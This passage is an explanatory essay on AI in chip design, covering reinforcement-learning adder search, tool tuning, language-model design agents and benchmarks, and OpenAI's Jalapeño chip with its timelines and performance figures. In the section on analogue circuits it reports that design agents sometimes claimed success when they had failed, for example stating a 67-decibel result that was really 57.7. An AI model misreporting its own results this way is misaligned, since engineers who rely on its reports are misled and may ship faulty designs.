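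Roy, Raiman and colleagues at NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to search for better adders in *PrefixRL* (2021). Their system represents an adder as a tree. It starts with a working design, adds or removes one point in the tree at a time, then repairs the rest so that the circuit still adds correctly. A synthesis program turns each version into gates and measures its area and delay, and the reward is the improvement in these measurements. AlphaChip had to learn from a proxy because real measurements took too long, but an adder is small enough to measure after every change. The circuits also need little extra verification because every permitted tree gives the right sum.

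The best 64-bit adders took up to 30% less area than earlier designs with the same delay. NVIDIA later reported that an adder from the system was 25% smaller than one from a leading EDA tool, and that its Hopper GPUs contained nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits. The search for the 64-bit adder took more than 32,000 GPU-hours, but a company can use the result in many chips. The effect on a whole chip is modest. If adders filled 2% of the silicon, making them 25% smaller would free 0.5% of it. Google's AlphaEvolve and the work on OpenAI's Jalapeño chip have since applied AI to arithmetic circuits too.

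EDA companies used machine learning to choose the settings of their own tools. A layout program has many options, such as how much effort to put into timing and how tightly to pack the gates. Twenty options with three values each give about 3.5 billion combinations, and each trial can take hours. Engineers had chosen the settings by experience and guesswork. Synopsys launched DSO.ai in 2020 to take over this task by running many trials in parallel and learning which settings to try next.

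In 2023 Synopsys announced that customers had used DSO.ai for 100 tape-outs, and that some had more than tripled their productivity or cut power by up to 25%. The number of tape-outs is good evidence that companies found the product useful. The other figures are best cases that Synopsys selected. It did not give a typical result or say how well the engineers had tuned their tools beforehand. Independent tests of such products are rare because their licences are restrictive.

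Researchers have published tests of a similar method, NVIDIA's AutoDMP, which uses Bayesian optimisation to adjust the settings of a placement program called DREAMPlace. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. In the 2023 tests by Cheng and colleagues, AutoDMP tried 200 settings for each design. Its layouts needed 10% to 41% less wire than those from Google's method in all six cases, and less than those from Cadence's placer in two. But in one case the finished layout broke the factory's rules in about 31,000 places. The tests did not include DREAMPlace with its ordinary settings, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from tuning.

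### Goals that people had already stated as numbers

Each of these systems optimized a measure that people had chosen. PrefixRL had the easiest task, because designers want an adder to have low area and delay, and those were the quantities it optimized. AlphaChip had a harder task, and even its designers did not settle on a single formula. The weight on density was 0.01 in the *Nature* paper, 1 in the released code and 0.5 in the advice Google's engineers gave the San Diego researchers. A more powerful search would not have corrected a badly chosen formula, and might have exploited its faults more thoroughly.

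One way around this problem is to learn the goal from examples. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that a good placement depends on many things besides wire length, including power delivery and the space left around each macro. It proposes inferring the reward from layouts made by human experts. Engineers then don't have to write down everything they want, but the method still relies on their judgement, and it would be harder to apply to a new kind of chip without expert layouts to learn from.

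Other decisions, such as choosing an architecture or deciding what to test, had no usable score, which limited how much the tools could do to prevent a stall. If layout took a quarter of a team's working time, automating all of it would let the team finish only 1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33 times as many designs. At the 20% annual productivity growth that SEMATECH estimated in 1997, that gain equals less than two years of progress. The tools of this period therefore fit Vinge's unstated premise that machines could do only the routine work, although they expanded what counted as routine.

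Language-model agents can now handle more of the design process than these tools, because they can write code, read error messages and operate several design programs in turn. *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents* (2026) uses such agents to work on the OpenROAD software itself, to try to improve the quality of its layouts. *OpenLayout* (2026) describes an agent that runs the whole of physical design, the task DARPA set in 2018, in an average of 53 interactions with the design software. Its small and medium designs met their timing targets with few or no violations of the factory's rules, but some larger designs still had violations or signals that arrived too late.

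## AI agents that design whole chips, 2025–2026

In 2026 several groups published design agents, language-model systems that operate chip-design tools themselves to turn a written description into a finished layout. These agents are the most direct test so far of Vinge's premise that machines can do only the routine part of design.

### How a design agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. A design agent adds a program, called a harness, that lets the model edit files, run commands and see the results. The harness also stores notes, because a chip project produces far more text than a model can read at once. Design Conductor, which Krishna and colleagues described in March 2026, needs mainly three abilities: running commands, editing files and starting further copies of the model for subtasks. It built a processor as follows:

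1. It wrote a design proposal and checked it by tracing instructions through the planned circuit, one clock tick at a time.
2. It wrote the RTL code for each block, along with a testbench, and corrected the block until it passed.
3. It ran test programs on the whole simulated processor and on Spike, an existing simulator of the same instruction set, and compared the results.
4. It ran the synthesis and layout tools, read the timing reports and changed the RTL code where signals arrived too late.

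In one bug from the third step, for example, the processor stored its third value in register 5 instead of register 2. The agent searched the recorded signals and found that the processor had just jumped to another part of the program. The processor had already fetched the instruction after the jump and should have discarded it, but executed it. The agent traced the fault to the logic for discarding instructions.

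A design agent can use an error message or a wrong value to work out where to look for a fault, whereas AlphaChip received only a score. Repairing designs with this kind of feedback seems to matter more than anything else in the harness. *ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) separately tested three parts of its agent, which were repair, a library of technical knowledge, and lessons from earlier attempts. Repair helped most on all three sets of tasks. With all three parts, the agent solved 50% of a sample of analogue tasks, compared with 20% without them.

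### A processor from a 219-word description

Design Conductor's 219-word instructions specified a basic version of RISC-V, an open instruction set, and a five-stage pipeline. They also named the layout tools, set a target of 1.6 GHz and called for the highest possible score on CoreMark, a small processor benchmark. In 12 hours the agent produced several complete layouts without human help. According to the tools' timing analysis, the fastest could run at 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the target. It scored 3,261 on CoreMark, which Krishna and colleagues compare to an Intel Celeron SU2300 from mid-2011.

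That comparison is generous. The Celeron was a real chip with 45-nanometre transistors, while the agent's processor, VerCore, exists only as a layout for a hypothetical 7-nanometre process. The layout uses ASAP7, an academic design kit that imitates a factory's description of its transistors and layout rules, so manufacturing VerCore would require redoing the physical design for an actual factory. VerCore is also tiny. Without its caches, it covers 2,809 square micrometres, so about 300,000 copies would fit on the largest die that a factory can print in one piece.

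The agent did make some architectural decisions. When a program branches, a pipelined processor loses one or two clock ticks while it fetches the right instruction. Losing only one requires extra logic, which might have slowed the clock. The agent built both versions all the way to layout and found that the one-tick version was fast enough. A human architect would normally rely on experience, because building both takes too long. The agent used cheap machine time instead of judgement, although it reached the same answer as the designers of early RISC processors.

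The agent's judgement was poor in other places. It often designed circuits with overly long signal paths and noticed only when it saw the timing report. Once, after missing the timing target, it started to rebuild the pipeline before looking for a simpler cause. It sometimes read RTL code like ordinary software and concluded that fewer lines would make a faster chip. It also needed measurable targets. When it wasn't told to keep the average instruction within 1.5 clock cycles, it sometimes produced a much slower processor.

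For these reasons, Krishna and colleagues think experienced architects will still have to guide such systems. But they expect teams using these systems to finish the most complex chips in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. One small processor is weak evidence for that forecast. They also mention tests on a much larger processor with a 13-stage pipeline, but give no measurements.

Some people in the industry also objected that many RISC-V processors are open source, so the language model had probably seen similar designs in its training data. If agents can only reproduce existing designs, they could still save work, as reusing finished blocks did after 1997, but they could not supply the new architectures that hardware progress increasingly depends on.

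### An accelerator with no public predecessor

Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor 2.0*, call this objection "specious", but their next design also partly answers it. In May they described VerTQ, an accelerator for TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing the data a language model keeps in memory about text it has already processed. They knew of no existing hardware for TurboQuant. The agent received the research paper, a software version and a few hundred words of instructions. In 80 hours it worked out an architecture, wrote and tested the RTL code, and produced an FPGA layout with 5,129 arithmetic units running at 125 MHz.

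The agent cannot have copied VerTQ as a whole. It could have seen many public examples of the parts, such as floating-point multipliers, and Google's researchers had supplied the mathematics, but the agent decided how to arrange the parts. The FPGA consists of four dies with slow connections between them, so the agent organised the design to send few signals from one die to another. It also built its own circuit for calculating exponentials, found that the formula was too inaccurate for some inputs and replaced it with a better one. In 1993, people still did this kind of architectural work almost entirely by hand.

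However, people had already made several important design decisions. The instructions suggested placing VerTQ between the processor and memory, set the clock speed, and told the agent to leave out error handling, which a commercial product would usually need. Testing was also limited, because Krishna and colleagues had too few simulation servers to run the full language model on more than 64 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. They would have liked to test 32,000. They do not report manufacturing VerTQ, but they estimate that it would cover 5.7 square millimetres in a 16-nanometre process.

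VerTQ cost 12 times as much in model use as VerCore. Most of the agent's spending went on verification and timing, as it does in human teams. The main bottleneck was that people could not review the agent's work as fast as the agent produced it. The only remedy Krishna and colleagues had found was to think through the main limits on speed, power and area before starting.

### From a description to physical sign-off

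ChipOmni's largest design, published in November 2026, is a small but complete system. Wang and colleagues gave the agent a written description in three stages. The agent designed a minimal processor, then a better one with a five-stage pipeline, and then added memory, a timer and connections to other devices. No person intervened after the start. Over 16 sessions the agent fixed 12 recorded problems, including syntax errors, a tool that ran out of time and wrong values on the chip's output pins. It then used OpenROAD to produce a layout of 5.42 square millimetres with 224,181 standard cells, the ready-made gates from a factory's library.

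The layout passed every physical sign-off check, but these checks cannot confirm that the processor does everything its users need. The timing target was easy to meet. At 25 MHz, each signal has 40 nanoseconds to arrive, and even the slowest had almost 24 to spare. Wang and colleagues have not manufactured the chip, and say that only tests on silicon can confirm it works.

They do not name the manufacturing process, but the 1.8-volt supply and the choice of tools suggest a 130-nanometre process, which was new around 2001. If a standard cell has about ten transistors on average, the chip has roughly two million, more than Intel's 80486 of 1989 but fewer than its Pentium of 1993, the year of Vinge's forecast. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors, about 100,000 times as many as the chip.

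| Design | Process | Area (mm²) | Clock | Silicon reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore | 7 nm, academic kit | 0.0028 without caches | 1.48 GHz | No |
| VerTQ | 16 nm, estimated | 5.7 | 125 MHz on an FPGA | No |
| ChipOmni's system | Probably 130 nm | 5.42 | 25 MHz | No |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | 4 nm | About 1,600 | About 2 GHz | Yes |

Comparing chips by size alone exaggerates the difference, because much of a GPU consists of copies of the same few blocks. An agent that designs one of these blocks well has done a larger share of the work than the block's area suggests. But the blocks of a large chip also need to work together, and Siemens EDA's analysts suspect that more of the risk now lies there.

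Agents can also improve a larger design that already exists. In *CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera et al., 2026), agents added features to BOOM, an open-source processor that runs instructions out of order to save time, as most fast processors do. The changed processor was substantially faster and still met its limits on clock speed and area. It also ran a standard suite of more than 25 trillion instructions without failing. This is much stronger evidence of correctness than VerCore's tests, but the agents started from a processor that people had spent years developing.

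### How often agents succeed

A description of one successful design does not show how many attempts failed. In the largest published test, *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, November 2026), four agents made 9,136 attempts to design or improve hardware that runs small language models. The agents used recent models from OpenAI (Sol 5.6 and Astra 6) and Anthropic (Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5). Every design was for an FPGA.

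On the main design tasks, the evaluators accepted between 48% and 61% of each agent's attempts. The agents could both reuse an architecture and create one, but they were better at reusing one. They succeeded in 48% to 79% of attempts, depending on the task, when adapting a working accelerator to a new language model, but in only 26% to 40% when building a full-size design from little more than a description of its connections.

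In a second test, the agents started with a correct design and tried to make it at least 5% faster with at most 2% more circuitry. They succeeded in 569 of 1,536 attempts. Successful attempts typically gained 12% to 17%, depending on the agent, compared with about 12% for the reference designs that Wang and colleagues had optimised. But in 571 attempts, the agent finished without a correct design. A company can make many attempts and keep the best design only if it can tell which designs are correct.

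Agents without special preparation do worse at physical design. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 353 tasks. The best models scored about 82% on questions about basic knowledge. But when writing scripts for the two leading commercial layout programs, the best model, GPT-5.5, got only 45.5% right for one and 42.2% for the other on its first attempt. The models scored about nine out of ten for understanding reports, but only about five out of ten for finding the cause of a problem or fixing it. GPT-5.5 is no longer among the best models, so current scores are probably higher.

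*ChipBench* (2026) covers earlier stages of design. It has 44 tasks on writing complex Verilog, a language for RTL code, and 89 on debugging it. Another 132 require writing a reference model, a simple program that calculates the right answers for a testbench. Reference models are especially useful for agents. Design Conductor, for example, could check VerCore automatically only because people had already written a reference model, Spike.

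### Analogue circuits

Analogue circuits are harder to design automatically than digital ones. They handle continuously varying voltages instead of ones and zeros, and even a tiny unintended capacitance between two wires can spoil the result. Engineers therefore still do much of the design by hand, and nothing comparable to logic synthesis exists.

Noori Zadeh, Prasad and Elamien (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Design of a Nanowatt Biomedical Low-Pass Filter*, used agents to design a filter for wearable heart monitors. The filter had to remove signals above about 250 Hz while using less than 50 billionths of a watt. People wrote the specification, supplied a reference design and listed ten research papers. The agents combined ideas from the papers, simulated the results and kept the changes that helped. In October 2026 they had a complete layout for a 130-nanometre process. In simulation, the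 filter had 41.6% less noise than the reference design at about the same power.

The agents designed a circuit arrangement that Noori Zadeh and colleagues consider new, in which two halves of the filter share one current. This removes several noisy transistors. An early version worked in only one of 22 combinations of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature, so the agents added a small circuit to keep the current steady. The final filter still met every specification in only 16 of 45 combinations. Nobody has manufactured it yet, whereas the published filters used for comparison are real chips with measured results.

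Humans approved the layout plan and made four decisions, including whether to accept a missed requirement under one set of conditions. They also withdrew their approval of one choice after the agents measured how much area it took up. This is a reasonable division of work while agents are unreliable, but it requires people who understand the circuit.

Yoshioka (2026), in *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, used agents to design several common analogue blocks for a 130-nanometre process. These included an analogue-to-digital converter, which turns a voltage into a number, and a clock generator, which took an agent 52 hours to design. Despite the title, the study simulated the layouts but did not send them for manufacture. It also did not account for the random differences between transistors that often limit analogue circuits.

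The agents sometimes reported success when they had failed. In one case the converter needed a signal-to-noise figure of at least 60 decibels. The agent reported 67, but it had measured the effect of the wires incorrectly. The correct figure was 57.7, which made the converter about one and a half bits less precise than reported. A separate checking program caught the mistake, and the agent later rearranged the capacitors and reached 63.7. Yoshioka concludes that agents are good at designing circuits to a specification but poor at checking their own work and knowing when to stop.

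### Commercial tools and their users

The big EDA companies sell their own drafting tools and also supply older programs that other developers' agents operate. The agents in *PDAGENT-BENCH* used layout tools from Cadence and Synopsys. *A3D* (Nallathambi, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used Siemens's Catapult, which converts ordinary software into RTL code.

Agents may therefore increase demand for existing EDA tools while making it easier to change suppliers. Engineers take a long time to learn a complicated program, and Krishna and colleagues expect companies to switch more readily when an agent operates the tools. Vendors would then have to compete on the quality of their algorithms.

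There is little evidence from commercial users of the published agents. Industry partners are trying ChipOmni, but its developers have not reported any results. OpenAI's Jalapeño is better evidence about commercial design because AI contributed to a chip that a company intended to use.

### The shortage of design data

Language models learned to program from vast amounts of public code, but chip companies keep most of their designs secret, and the manuals and scripts for commercial EDA tools are rarely public. Li and colleagues found the effect of this in the models' failed scripts. In about 92% of them, the model chose the right command but got its details wrong.

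Chip companies can fix many of these mistakes without training a new model, by giving an existing one information they already have. In the tests for *OpenLayout*, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 18.9% of the scripts for one commercial tool right on its first attempt. It got 60% right when it could search the manuals, and 80% with notes and sample scripts from experienced engineers. Some of that last gain may reflect similarities between the samples and the test questions, since the same group prepared both.

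Old designs are valuable for the same reason. Yoshioka gave one agent a description of an earlier converter, with all confidential details removed, and gave two others only a specification. The first agent finished its initial layout in 0.9 hours, while the others took 8.9 and 11.3 hours. Its final layout was also much smaller than theirs. Established companies have decades of such designs, so the shortage of public data holds them back less than it does startups and universities.

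To protect their secrets, factories usually forbid customers to send process files to outside companies, so designers cannot use the best language models if those run only in the cloud. Yoshioka therefore tested two open models on a university's own computers with files for a commercial 65-nanometre process. Kimi K3 completed five of six tasks and MiniMax M3 completed two. Neither could repair a faulty circuit from a description of its symptoms.

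Li (2026), in *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design*, argues that more records of past projects would not be enough, because they cover only designs that engineers and their tools already considered sensible, while many difficult problems come from unusual combinations of ordinary conditions. If four independent conditions each occur in one design out of 100, all four occur together in one out of 100 million. Li works for a chip-design startup and offers no experiments, but the argument is sound for a system that only imitates old designs. It is weaker for agents that test new designs, because a simulator can produce data on a combination that no engineer has tried.

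Developers can also generate some training data automatically. *ChipBench* includes software that produced more than 2,200 reference models from 10,000 pieces of Verilog code. Automatic generation works best where a program can check the result, so the data shortage is partly a verification problem.

### Costly verification

In hardware that runs language models, a fault may not affect the output right away. For example, a block might save a result before the next block is ready to receive it, then save it again a few clock cycles later. The current output is still correct, but the extra entry in memory will make a later output wrong. A short test that checks only outputs will miss the fault.

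Such faults were common in *AIChipBench*. After the evaluators accepted 69 designs, they tested them again with new inputs and conditions, such as slow memory or a reset mid-run. Forty-five failed, even though the new tests were no longer than the original ones. 96% of the individual test runs were still correct, but a chip has to be correct in nearly every case, because a serious fault means paying for new masks. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a set of masks for a 2-nanometre process costs more than $30 million.

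Better feedback made the agents much more successful. Wang and colleagues told some agents only that an output was wrong and showed others the first incorrect value in the chip's memory. The first group produced 144 accepted designs in 384 attempts and the second produced 295, in nearly the same total time. Many failures therefore happened because the agents had too little information about faults they could have fixed. But such precise feedback requires someone to first supply a reference model that specifies every stored value at every step.

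Checking a design also takes a long time. One full round of tests and synthesis for a fairly small design took 162 minutes, so an agent could complete fewer than five rounds in the 12 hours allowed. Larger designs need far more testing. At a million instructions a second, the 25 trillion instructions that Cui and colleagues ran on BOOM would take about 290 days on one machine. They used FPGAs and many computers in parallel. Their software, not the agent, set the tests a design had to pass.

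Agents can also write tests, but not yet well. Wang and colleagues had ChipOmni write assertions, which are statements that must always be true of a correct design, for 83 real circuits. The assertions caught only 18.3% of the faults deliberately added to the circuits, compared with 10.2% when the underlying language model worked without ChipOmni. Human engineers would therefore still have to find most of the bugs in some other way.

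If design comes to take much less work but verification does not, companies will be able to produce many more designs than they can verify. Hardware would keep improving, but its pace would be limited by simulators, test machines and the engineers who decide what to check. More computers can ease the first two limits, but deciding what to check is closer to the kind of work that Vinge thought people could not automate.

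### Vague specifications

An agent also needs to know the design's requirements. Yoshioka's agent initially made the clock generator about five times as large as necessary because nobody had given it an area limit. A human engineer would have known to keep it small because silicon costs money. Requirements such as "easy to program" or "useful for next year's AI models" are even harder to specify because no tool can measure them. ChipOmni's developers acknowledge that they have not tested it on requirements that are hard to check automatically.

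Existing software can sometimes serve as the specification. *A3D* starts with a scientific program, finds the part that takes the most time and designs an accelerator for it. The original program also provides the correct outputs for testing the accelerator. Nallathambi and colleagues used this method on large programs for molecular dynamics and quantum chemistry without human help during the design. The method avoids much of the work of writing a specification, but it works only for tasks that people already know how to program. Someone also still has to decide which program is worth designing a chip for.

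## What AI contributed to a leading-edge chip, OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is far larger than the designs that AI agents have produced on their own, and it already runs in a laboratory. People led the design with help from AI, so the project is evidence of how much AI can speed up a good engineering team. The dates of each stage also show how much time a company could save by designing faster.

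Jalapeño is an inference chip, meaning it runs trained language models and does not train new ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, it has 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, runs at 1.7 GHz and is rated at 700 watts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it in a 3-nanometre process, and its one compute die is about as large as a factory can print in one piece.

### Nine months or sixteen

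When OpenAI (2026) announced the chip in June with its partner Broadcom, it said that going from initial design to tape-out took nine months, which it believes is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance custom chip. In their SemiAnalysis article *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months to the same tape-out in November 2025.

The two figures start at different points. Shan and colleagues start in mid-2024, when OpenAI hired the first members of the team. The nine months start with the first RTL code, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from the conference where OpenAI's engineers presented the chip. The engineers' timeline puts the architecture concept in late 2024, so the nine-month figure leaves out at least the early architectural work, which would be the hardest part of design to automate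 if Vinge's premise is right.

| Date | Event | Months from tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | First hiring | –16 |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept | About –12 |
| About February 2025 | First RTL code | –9 |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 0 |
| August 2026 | Published test results; revised version in the factory | 9 |
| End of 2026 (planned) | First deployment | 13 |
| End of 2027 (planned) | Most of the output | 25 |

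Even 16 months is fast. Tom's Hardware gives 18 to 24 months as the usual design time for such a chip, and Krishna and colleagues gave 18 to 36 for leading-edge chips in general. But speed alone does not prove that AI was responsible. Google designed, built and deployed its first TPU in 15 months without language models, whereas Jalapeño will have taken about 22 from the first RTL code to deployment. The TPU was a much simpler chip on an older process, so the comparison is not quite fair to OpenAI, but it does show that a determined company with one clear use for a chip could work much faster than the industry average before language models were available.

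### What the models did

*Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) credits OpenAI's models with exploring implementations, shortening the cycle of design, measurement and verification, and improving arithmetic circuits. Shortening the cycle probably saved the most time. Jalapeño's engineers started without a complete specification and repeatedly changed the design, measuring each result on language-model workloads. ServeTheHome reports that they made major changes, which are usually expensive at a late stage, up to the day they froze the code.

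Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* reports that Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, described engineers using hundreds of agents to verify circuits, meet timing targets and save area. In a podcast quoted in Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the engineers' work on circuits as taking parts that people had already optimised and "just pour[ing] compute into it". He thought human designers would have needed weeks to find the same improvements.

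OpenAI published more detail in November. *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the team began using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at the start of 2025. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and produced its result in one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder was also about 15% smaller but still took two cycles.

The savings were smaller for whole units. Shan and colleagues report that in August OpenAI put them at 8% of the area of the vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, and 10% of the area of the matrix engine. The November figures were about 13% and 10%. These cover only standard cells, so the vector unit's figure may be higher because it leaves out memory and other parts that the models did not shrink.

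These savings help a chip only modestly. If the two kinds of unit filled half of the compute die, making them 10% smaller would free 5% of the die for other circuits. The models' changes also improved speed and power in the affected blocks, but they cannot account for most of Jalapeño's advantage over older chips. PrefixRL had already made the same kind of easily measured improvement to adders in 2021.

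AI made a larger difference to the software. A new chip needs kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, as fast as the hardware allows. For selected parts of the model GPT-OSS, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as kernels written by human experts. OpenAI also used its coding agent Codex to get three language models running well on Jalapeño within two months, although none was in the original plan.

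This changed what kind of chip the engineers could build. Jalapeño fetches data from memory before a program requests it, and TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* notes that its performance therefore depends on predicting correctly what the program will need. People find such hardware tedious to program well, but OpenAI's engineers could accept this because Codex searches for the best fetching pattern for each operation. At least for language models, AI is therefore easing the software problem behind Vinge's 2007 scenario.

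### What people and Broadcom did

OpenAI does not credit its models with the architecture. Its engineers chose to give each group of cores its own slice of memory, add a separate fast network for the messages that cores exchange most often, and use one type of chip for every phase of inference. They based these choices on how OpenAI's own language models behave in use. A company without that experience would first have had to find out what to build, and making RTL code easier to write would not have provided that knowledge.

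The engineers also had help from companies that had done similar work many times. OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed specific expertise, including in connectivity, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Broadcom handled the silicon implementation and supplied the network switches, while Celestica worked on the boards and racks. Futurum Group emphasises Broadcom's decade of experience with packaging, and Tom's Hardware suggests that Broadcom's reuse of existing logic was another reason for the short schedule. Such reuse, which does not require AI, did more than any other change to narrow the productivity gap in the 1990s.

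Nobody has published a comparison that separates these causes, and making one would be hard because no company will design the same chip twice. In *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, an interview with Ho, Lorica (2026) says AI helped compress "parts of" the development cycle. That description fits the evidence better than crediting AI for the whole nine months.

### How good the chip is

OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark for serving language models. It compared the chip with two versions of NVIDIA's Blackwell, the GB200 and GB300, using each chip's rated power. None of the systems in these tests used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. The last column multiplies the advantage per kilowatt by the ratio of the power ratings:

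| Language model | Compared with | Peak output per kilowatt | Time to full response (seconds) | Peak output per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times | 1.03 against 1.80 | 1.1 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times | 1.65 against 5.99 | 0.8 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times | 1.56 against 5.31 | 0.8 times |

At peak output, Jalapeño therefore does about the same work as Blackwell or slightly less, but it uses roughly half the power and responds sooner. Power matters more to OpenAI than the number of chips because, as Shan and colleagues explain, the company can buy chips more quickly than it can get electricity for its data centres.

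OpenAI also reports that Jalapeño produces 104 times as much output as the GB300 on DeepSeek R1 when each user receives 169 tokens a second. This is true but not very informative, because 169 tokens a second was the fastest the GB300 could go in the test, and at that speed it can serve very few users at once.

Shan and colleagues watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory but did not run the full set of tests themselves, and OpenAI supplied all the numbers. The tests used single questions, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, and the language models were older and smaller than the best open ones. Agents work through many steps with much longer contexts, which puts more strain on memory and networks. SemiAnalysis has seen no results for Jalapeño on its benchmark for agentic work.

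Their most important objection is that Blackwell is the wrong chip to compare Jalapeño with. Blackwell uses a 4-nanometre process and an older type of HBM, so some of Jalapeño's advantage comes from better manufacturing and memory. NVIDIA's Rubin uses the same process generation and type of HBM as Jalapeño, and customers were already receiving it in August. Against the best public figures for Rubin, from July, Jalapeño produced more text per megawatt and about the same amount per dollar. Rubin's figures included speculative decoding and Jalapeño's did not, so Jalapeño may have more room to improve. But the software for both chips was immature, so Rubin's results may improve too.

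Going by their specifications, Jalapeño and Rubin are about equally power-efficient. Jalapeño's revised version can do 13,400 trillion 4-bit operations a second on 700 watts, or 19 trillion per watt. One of Rubin's dies can do 17,500 trillion on 900 to 1,150 watts, or 15 to 19 trillion per watt. Jalapeño's lead in the tests probably comes from keeping its circuits busy, which depends on the architecture and the software. A first chip that competes with NVIDIA's newest is still an unusual achievement, since most companies' first attempts are poor.

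### AMD and AlphaEvolve

Work on AMD's chips is a better test than Jalapeño of whether AI can improve circuits, because AMD's engineers had already refined their processors over many generations. Jalapeño came from a new team, so its first versions may have left more to improve. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's models, using the same methods, rewrote the RTL code of important blocks in AMD's leading GPU and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%.

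OpenAI estimates that this took less than five months and would normally have taken about a year. According to 凤凰网, AMD put some of the changes into a chip it recently sent for manufacture and saved others for later products. AMD also confirmed improvements of less than 10% in blocks of its next leading processor. The 14% is a best case. AMD sells chips to OpenAI, so neither company is a neutral judge. Still, AMD would take a large financial risk by putting the new circuits into a product without believing they worked.

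Google had an earlier and much smaller success. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The system removed unnecessary bits from the code for an arithmetic circuit that TPUs use for matrix multiplication. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU. However, the ordinary synthesis tools independently found the same saving at a later stage, so the finished chip probably gained little from it.

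Between the AlphaEvolve and AMD results, models progressed from removing bits that existing software would have removed anyway to improving blocks that expert teams had already optimised. Even the newest chips give an outdated picture of this progress. GPT-4o was several months old when Jalapeño's engineers began to use it, and the chip will reach its first users at the end of 2026. OpenAI's engineers have since started using GPT-6 Astra, which the November publication also tests on designing a whole RISC-V processor from a specification.

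### How much time faster design can save

The first chips normally come back from the factory about six months after tape-out, although a customer can pay to speed this up, according to the Polish news site CentrumXP. Shan and colleagues' account fits this, because they counted three months of laboratory work by late August, so the first chips would have arrived in about May. But according to OpenAI's timeline, software was running on the chip in early 2026, which would mean the factory was faster.

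Suppose design takes *D* months and everything from tape-out to use takes *M* months. If AI makes design *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

(*D* + *M*) ÷ (*D*/*s* + *M*).

As *s* grows, this approaches (*D* + *M*) ÷ *M*, and no improvement in design speed can take it further. For Jalapeño, *D* is nine months, and *M* is 13 months to first deployment or 25 to volume output:

| Design time | Total to first deployment | Total to volume output |
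|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 22 months | 34 months |
| 4.5 months | 17.5 months (1.3 times as fast) | 29.5 months (1.2 times) |
| None | 13 months (1.7 times) | 25 months (1.4 times) |

If all 16 months since the first hiring count as design, the limits rise to 29 ÷ 13 ≈ 2.2 times and 41 ÷ 25 ≈ 1.6 times. But OpenAI spent much of that time building a team, which it will not have to do again for its next chip.

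OpenAI may already have achieved a good part of the possible gain from faster chip design. If Jalapeño's design would otherwise have taken 18 to 24 months, shortening it to nine cut the total time to deployment from 31–37 months to 22, a speedup of 1.4 to 1.7 times. Eliminating the remaining nine months would add only a further speedup of about the same size.

Besides waiting for the factory, engineers spend the 13 months after tape-out testing the chips, writing software and correcting mistakes, and AI can help with each of these tasks. By August, a revised version of Jalapeño with about 25% better performance per watt was in the factory. If OpenAI puts a revised version into service instead of the first, the design will have gone through the factory twice. Avoiding a second six-month manufacturing run would cut the total from 22 months to 16, saving more than halving the design time would.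 Better verification could therefore speed up hardware more than faster design, particularly since few custom chips work the first time.

Volume production is harder to speed up. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects a limited number of systems in 2026 and more capacity in 2027. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* describes talks about filling one data centre with about 300 megawatts of the chips. By Shan and colleagues' figures, 128 chips and their host computers draw about 160 kilowatts, so 300 megawatts would power about 240,000 chips. To install that many, OpenAI needs factory capacity, memory, buildings and electricity, none of which a better design tool directly supplies.

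### Chips that overlap

This calculation gives the time that one chip takes, but progress also depends on the interval between chips, which can be shorter because several generations can be developed at once. By August 2026, before OpenAI had deployed any Jalapeño chips, it was well into developing the second generation and had begun work on the third.

Suppose one team starts a new design as soon as it finishes the last. If each design takes nine months, the company can release a chip every nine months, even though each chip takes 22 months to reach its first users. If AI cuts the design time to three months, the company can release a chip every three months, but each chip still takes 16 months to reach its first users.

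A shorter interval between chips speeds up progress only if each chip is still a substantial improvement. If three quick designs each add a third as much as one slow design, the company is no further ahead and has to pay for three sets of masks. It also has to test each generation, prepare software for it and sell enough of it to recover the cost. A company that wants shorter intervals can already hire a second design team, so money and demand probably limit the interval as much as design time does.

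The interval between designs matters most for improvements that engineers can check on a computer. If a model finds a smaller multiplier today, the team can put it into the next chip to tape out. When designs come every three months, the wait is short, and each design can benefit from the latest AI.

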